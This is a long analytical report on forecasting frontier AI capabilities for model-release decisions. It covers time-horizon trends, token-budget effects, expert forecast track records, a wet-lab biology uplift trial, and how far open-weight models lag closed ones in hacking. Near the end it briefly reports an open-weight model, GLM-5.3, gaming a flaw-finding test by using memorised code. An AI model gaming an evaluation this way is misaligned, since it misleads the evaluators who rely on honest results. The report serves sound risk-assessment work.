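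Without a token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes them fail often enough for AISI to calculate one and compare models over time, but the resulting horizon understates what they can do. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks even that is too few for models to reach their best performance.

Leaving out one model at a time shows that no single model determined the February estimate. This check can't detect errors that affect all the models, such as those caused by the token limit or by a wrong guess about how long the hardest tasks take. The November estimate was well outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, and the next two models AISI reported on were also above the trend, so the narrow range was a poor guide to how far the estimate might move with new data.

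Other projects found broadly similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested hacking ability using 291 tasks and ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These similar rates make it unlikely that the growth is specific to AISI's exercises. But they are weaker evidence than three independent results, because Lyptus and AISI both use METR's general approach and all three test many of the same companies' models.

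### How measurement errors become errors in dates

If a test understates a model's horizon, a forecast that starts from that measurement will give dates that are too late. The error in months is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(true horizon ÷ measured horizon). In AISI's experiments with token budgets, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when they could use more tokens. That is a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a forecast based on the smaller budget would put a 14-hour horizon about 13 months away, although the best models already reach it with the larger budget.

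The table applies the same conversion to other errors. For METR's readings it uses the doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

| Source of error | Horizon | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, AISI | 2 or 14 hours | 2.8 | 13 |
| Token budget, Lyptus test of GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.1 or 10.5 hours | 1.8 | 10 |
| Confidence interval, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 16 |
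| Correction of a statistical mistake, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 or 12 hours | 0.3 | 1 |

The correction reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* shifted a prominent result by two and a half hours but the implied date by only about five weeks. Other statistical choices have similarly small effects. METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, which shifts the implied date by a month at most. Small token budgets and a shortage of long tasks distort the estimates far more.

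A given error corresponds to less time when progress is fast. At the 8-month doubling time, the gap between 2 and 14 hours would represent 22 months of progress instead of 13. This conversion assumes that the test underestimates the horizon by the same factor for every model, but AISI found that the larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper. If the doubling time was 4.7 months with the small budget, it would be about 2.9 months with the large one, and the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold.

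The same arithmetic gives the size of a safety buffer. Suppose a company wants to restrict access before a model's true horizon reaches 40 hours, and it tests new models every six months with the small budget. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon can grow 2.4-fold between tests, and the test underestimates it by a factor of 7. The company would therefore have to act once a test measured a horizon of about 2.4 hours, a seventeenth of the 40-hour threshold.

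A forecast error of a year can also determine whether a company should withhold a model. If the company expects a rival to publish an equally good model in 16 months, it may think waiting is worthwhile. But if the rival publishes 13 months earlier than expected, waiting gains only three months.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The standard way to check a forecasting method is a *backtest*, in which researchers fit the method to older models only and compare its predictions for newer models with the real results. Costa cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues as an example and wants every dated forecast to include a backtest with rules fixed in advance. Backtests are not yet routine, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

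However, the target dates of several published forecasts have since passed. Checking these forecasts is in one way a stricter test than a backtest, because the forecasters couldn't have fitted their method to results they had already seen.

METR's original trend is the longest-running case. Starting from 59 minutes in March 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours by November 2026, while doubling every three months gives about 100. If a working week means 40 hours, and the new figure refers to 50% success like the old one, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost 6 and the three-month trend too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but neither rate was close, and both came from the same paper. If the horizon is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach the one-month horizon METR forecast in mid-2027,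 more than a year before the earliest date in its original range.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Across all its quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the project had expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. The 80% horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the project's published graph predicted, because that graph contained an error.

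On the same central trajectory, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's reported figure is one week, and if that refers to 50% success, the 80% horizon is shorter still. So after following the trajectory almost exactly for a year, models now seem to be below it, at least those that METR can test publicly.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR published its result. The forecast used data from 14 reasoning models, whose horizons very closely fit an index of their scores on other benchmarks. METR then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. That result is consistent with the forecast, but it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 40 or 90 hours.

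Nearly all these checks depend on METR, and Costa tries to show how much in an audit of progress evidence up to August 2026. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time horizons. Costa argues that repeated results from one programme can't replace independent replication. The 73% figure probably exaggerates the concentration, though, because the audit counts each of METR's 26 models twice, at two different success rates. Counting each model once would give 26 of 45, or 58%.

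The audit's finding that none of its 35 open-weight models has a METR horizon also depends on the sample. METR's own log lists results for gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and several models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the gap is less serious for anyone deciding whether to publish weights than the finding suggests. Those results predate the task set METR introduced in 2026, which the audit used for its horizons. Costa does say that the sample is not a census.

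The audit is more persuasive on what happens when a test changes. Seven models had horizons measured on both METR's old and new tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Replacing the tasks therefore stretched the scale as well as shifting it, and a forecaster who joined old results to new ones without adjustment would see acceleration that came partly from the test. Seven models are too few to measure the stretch precisely. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% difference reliably.

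### Breaks in the trend

AI progress sometimes accelerates beyond its earlier trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in October 2025 would have expected to wait a year for gains that arrived in a little over six months.

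People outside Anthropic could hardly have seen this break at the time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The break becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, three of those models were better than anything the public had seen.

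METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, so a forecast based on compute would have missed it too. Its best guess is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic using AI in its own research. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that the index, which covers tasks with easily checked answers, could overstate the real improvement.

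The research group Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In these fields, companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A break in an overall index's trend may therefore be large for hacking and small or absent for laboratory biology. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect such breaks as well as extrapolate trends.

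### Single abilities

A particular dangerous ability can appear suddenly even when average performance across many tasks rises steadily. In Zero Energy, an AISI test that involves taking over a hardened company network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A forecaster who had only the earlier model's success rate would have been extrapolating from zero.

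Part of the reason is that a network attack succeeds only if every step works. If an attack has 32 steps and a mistake at any step ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed in 52%. A modest improvement in per-step reliability, which might look regular on a graph, can therefore cause a large jump in the success rate of the whole attack. The jump may be less sharp in practice, because real models can often go back and correct a mistake.

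Testers can get earlier warning by counting how many steps a model completes, as AISI does for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. Counting steps is easiest when the testers have laid out the route themselves. Zero Energy has no planted route, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found ways in that AISI had not intended. In a network like that, testers may not know how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

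## Expert forecasts checked against outcomes

People can allow for things that a curve fitted to past results leaves out, such as a company's plans or how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. Several organisations have asked experts to forecast what AI will do by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran most of these studies. It usually compares specialists with *superforecasters*, generalists who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments.

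### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 172 questions about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. So far, 38 of the questions have outcomes. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

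| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these results a probability of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. These forecasts may be closer to one mistake than to four, because general improvements in language models probably caused all four results. A forecaster who gives each result a 10% chance should give all four together a chance of 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but close to 1 in 10 if they nearly always occur together.

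The forecasters were cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

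The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have predicted the AI scores very poorly. Still, anyone who commissions an expert panel should probably use its median and compare it with a simple trend line.

### A virology threshold met years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* bears more directly on decisions to release models. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts' median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a language model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities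 Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments.

Most participants thought that no model would do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, at least five years earlier. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

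Nobody can check the risk estimates in the same way, because even a decade of observation would hardly show whether 0.3% or 1.5% a year was the better figure. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, or 0.4% with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions only "LLM safeguards", but according to the institute's longer description, these included a requirement that frontier models stay closed. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply to a frontier model whose weights are public.

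### The Active Site trial

The virology test measures how well a model answers written questions. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 to find out whether beginners could do more in a laboratory with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and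 a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Four of the people with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did so.

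The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with models also finished about six days earlier. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

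The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. The table gives the median forecasts reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The 30 biosecurity experts have no separate row, but their forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with models too |
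|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts were that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them, a gain of about 15 percentage points. That gain was clearly too high, since a rough calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 9 points worse to 6 points better. The trial is weaker evidence about relative gains. The forecasts imply that models make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within Hong and colleagues' confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few people succeeding in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

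The best-supported finding about the forecasters is therefore that they overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without a model. The virologists overestimated the most. But their two medians imply that models make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues' combined analysis estimates for the three core tasks. With 17 virologists this match could be luck, but it suggests that they misjudged beginners more than they misjudged the models.

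### Why test scores and practical help diverge

The same person can underestimate models' future test scores and overestimate how much models help people in practice. A biologist may underestimate how fast models improve and think they are years away from diagnosing failed experiments. The same biologist may also think that a beginner with a model that could do this would match a trained scientist, mistakenly assuming that a beginner mainly lacks information.

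On computer-based tasks, much of what beginners lack seems to be information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because it is a ratio of odds. Models gave no advantage on one set of long virology questions, where participants had already received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where a model would have helped.

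Laboratory work has other obstacles. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. During the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

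Poor elicitation may also have contributed. For example, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have changed the result.

Suppose a panel makes both errors when deciding whether to release a model. It estimates a 20% chance that outsiders will improve the model enough to pass a virology test within two years of release, and a 50% chance that a model that passes would give beginners dangerous help. The combined risk is 10%. Better estimates would be 90% and 10%, for a combined risk of 9%. The panel's total is nearly right because its errors almost cancel out, but once the model passes the test, the panel will put the risk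 at 50% when it should be 10%.

Whether that changes the decision depends on the stakes. Under the 2.2% limit from the earlier publish-or-wait example, the company should wait in all these cases. If the possible harm were small enough to raise the limit to 30%, the panel's error would stop a release that should go ahead.

Beginners with published weights may be able to do more than the trial showed. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer mistakes and other people may build tools that make them easier to use. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a beginner acting alone would face difficulties the participants didn't. According to an account by a member of the trial's team (METR, 2026), nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much models help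 in practice.

The same account proposes running trials about every six months to check the results of quicker tests, but only where developers can still change course after a bad result. A company that plans to publish a model's weights would have to finish the trial first, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial cost only $1.9 million but took four people more than a year.

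Learning the result only slightly changed the forecasters' views of the overall danger. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Afterwards, 65 of the 77 answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The original 0.3% is surprisingly low, because the median expert in the earlier study had said that the risk would be 1.5% once a model matched the best virologists on the test. A model had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median was no higher than the earlier baseline. The two surveys asked different groups of experts. The second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, not only those that caused 100,000 deaths, which should have raised the answer if anything. What experts say about how worried they would be if a model passed some test may therefore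 be a poor guide to how worried experts will be when it happens.

After seeing the results, the median respondent expected 7% of the people with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. Chance could easily move the result of a trial this size by three points in either direction, so the forecasters' agreement doesn't mean their forecasts are precise.

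### The 2025 survey of AI progress

The evidence is more encouraging for one-year forecasts of test scores. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

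| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

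The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because part of its accuracy came from averaging two opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. Forecasters on the site Metaculus also overestimated progress, with a median of about 66% among the 15 who answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024).

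The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, one of the abilities that matter most to a release decision. Forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI concluded from the forecasters' written explanations that many had ignored the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Such forecasts are partly about what companies will report, so a low one doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster expects weak models.

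About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, although only 70% did for Cybench. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. So the ranges were about as reliable as respondents claimed when they forecast benchmark scores, but much too narrow for revenue, which is one measure of AI's effect on the wider world.

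The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during the year.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

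Epoch AI takes the third row as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology, whereas forecasters overestimated such help in the Active Site trial. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the trial counted beginners who completed laboratory work, while the survey question depended on a rating that OpenAI gives its own models. A forecaster could have been right about what beginners could do and still have lost points for misjudging OpenAI's rating. Epoch AI also refers to GPT-5.2, a later model than any in the trial.

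### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with members of the public. Sarma and colleagues think surveying the same people repeatedly may help researchers distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Most of the panel's questions are still open. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces one of these, about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. There is clear evidence from 2026 on two other questions.

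In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed.

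The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original rate. The revised rate of 131 days would have implied a horizon of nearly six hours. In November, METR reported a one-week horizon. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the ratios between METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos suggest an 80% horizon of between 4 and 8 hours, which would be above both median forecasts. The median expert had not expected an eight-hour horizon until 2030, and the median superforecaster not until 2028.

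The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% that this would happen by 2030.

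On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in proof-checking software certified it the next day. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI's technology had played a key part in a similar breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations two months earlier.

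Even so, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". It requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that this takes a qualifying publication, at least two more years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave the 2027 question a 2% probability. His forecast will probably score very well, even though AI did what the question was meant to detect, and did so a year before the deadline. Mayland also suggested that the rule might explain the panel's low figure for 2030. Anyone who took the 20% as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability could have been badly misled.

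Wording caused a different problem in another of the panel's questions. The institute's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That expert should answer 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

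The institute corrected its report. It had chosen the indirect wording because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That reason is reasonable, but the wording makes the answer harder to use for a decision made today. titotal recommends asking both the direct question, to learn what people believe, and the indirect one, to score their forecasts.

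### Short records and long forecasts

A company considering whether to publish weights needs to know whose forecasts for the next several years to trust, and the results so far don't help much. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't favour either view, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that it would "naively" suggest that human-level machines are on track for 2030, the survey's median date.

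Forecasters can also state in advance which observations would change their minds. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. The median probability would rise to about 20% among experts and 18% among superforecasters if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would change the forecasts little, because many already expected models to master that benchmark by 2027. A developer could use such answers to choose its tests, since a result that everyone expects would do little to settle a disagreement about release.

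The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. If a company published a model's weights today, people would have been using and modifying them for more than three years by then.

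## How long withheld capabilities stay scarce

A company can also use today's best closed models to forecast what anyone will be able to download next summer. Developers of open-weight models have repeatedly matched the leading closed models some months after their release. The forecast requires an estimate of that delay and assumes that the pattern will continue with roughly the same delay.

### How researchers measure the lag

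*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open-weight model's lag as how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high on an index of ability. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses the same method, with one fixed version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so that models from 2024 and 2026 share a scale. Head Topics reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first scored 337 93 days before, which gives the usual figure of about three months. The lag had grown from 64 days to 93 with no change in the models'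 scores, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

A lag measured on the day an open-weight model is released understates how long abilities typically stay scarce. Suppose closed models improve in January and again in February. In April an open-weight model matches the January level, so its lag is three months. If the next open-weight model to match the February level arrives in August, the February abilities stay scarce for six months.

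Epoch AI calculates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on each day of a period and takes the average, which was four months for January to May 2026. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average would be six months. Under the more lenient rule, less precise scores make it easier for a model to count as having caught up.

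### Estimates since 2024

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are mostly longer for hacking than for general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. The Decoder reports a figure from Lyptus Research, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox.

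| Measured by | Models or period | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research | Models up to early 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Models up to September 2026 | Time horizon | 4.4 |
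| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

The last two rows differ partly because they concern different models. Barry's estimate predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, and K3.1 Pro did much better than GLM-5.3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, even after Moonshot had filtered its training. The hacking lag may therefore be shorter now than it was in October.

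There is no clear trend since 2024. Raschka's release-day lags are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla's measure of the gap fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek-R1, and has since widened to 3.3. So DeepSeek-R1 nearly closed the gap on Mozilla's measure but was more than four months behind on Raschka's. Both could be right if closed models had improved little in those months, but the two measures also use different tests.

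The choice of tests matters just as much for older models. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 that December. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout, well above most of the measured figures.

Forecasts that open-weight models will catch up have done badly so far. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open-weight model would be at the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best one three months behind. Mozilla calculates in its report that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's latest results show the horizon of the leading models doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and at that rate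 open-weight models aren't gaining on them. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### What distorts the estimates

Public benchmarks cause the largest known distortion. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a published test, which raises its score more than its ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Epoch AI says this problem may make its own estimate of the lag too short.

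Closed developers also have models they haven't released, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than the lag behind the best public one. If a company's unreleased model is ahead of everything public, its abilities will probably stay scarce for longer than any figure in the table. How much longer depends partly on whether rivals catch up by training on the model's answers, which they can't do until they have access to it, or through their own research, which they may already have started.

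Models given the same token budget can differ widely in cost. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per run in its simulated networks. A run that used them all cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. That helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek's runs got less far on average than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older. On the short tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models the open-weight ones matched. AISI says it did little to optimise the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.

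Memorised answers inflate scores too. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code reconstructed from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably affects estimates of absolute ability more than estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

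All these figures also hold only if people can run the models they download. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leading model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. People who can't run a large model can still pay a hosting company to run it, but the company can then see what they do.

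### Using the lag to date the next release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the method. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could build sophisticated software exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance.

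People expected this to take longer. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 12 months. The same article quotes Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep, who said of exploit writing that "nothing open-weight is close to that" only weeks before GLM-5.3 came out.

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but may not have equalled it on other tasks. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of around eight months on longer attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model practise hacking in controlled environments. The general lag between closed and open-weight models may be a poor guide to the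 lag for a skill that an open-weight developer has deliberately trained or tried to remove.

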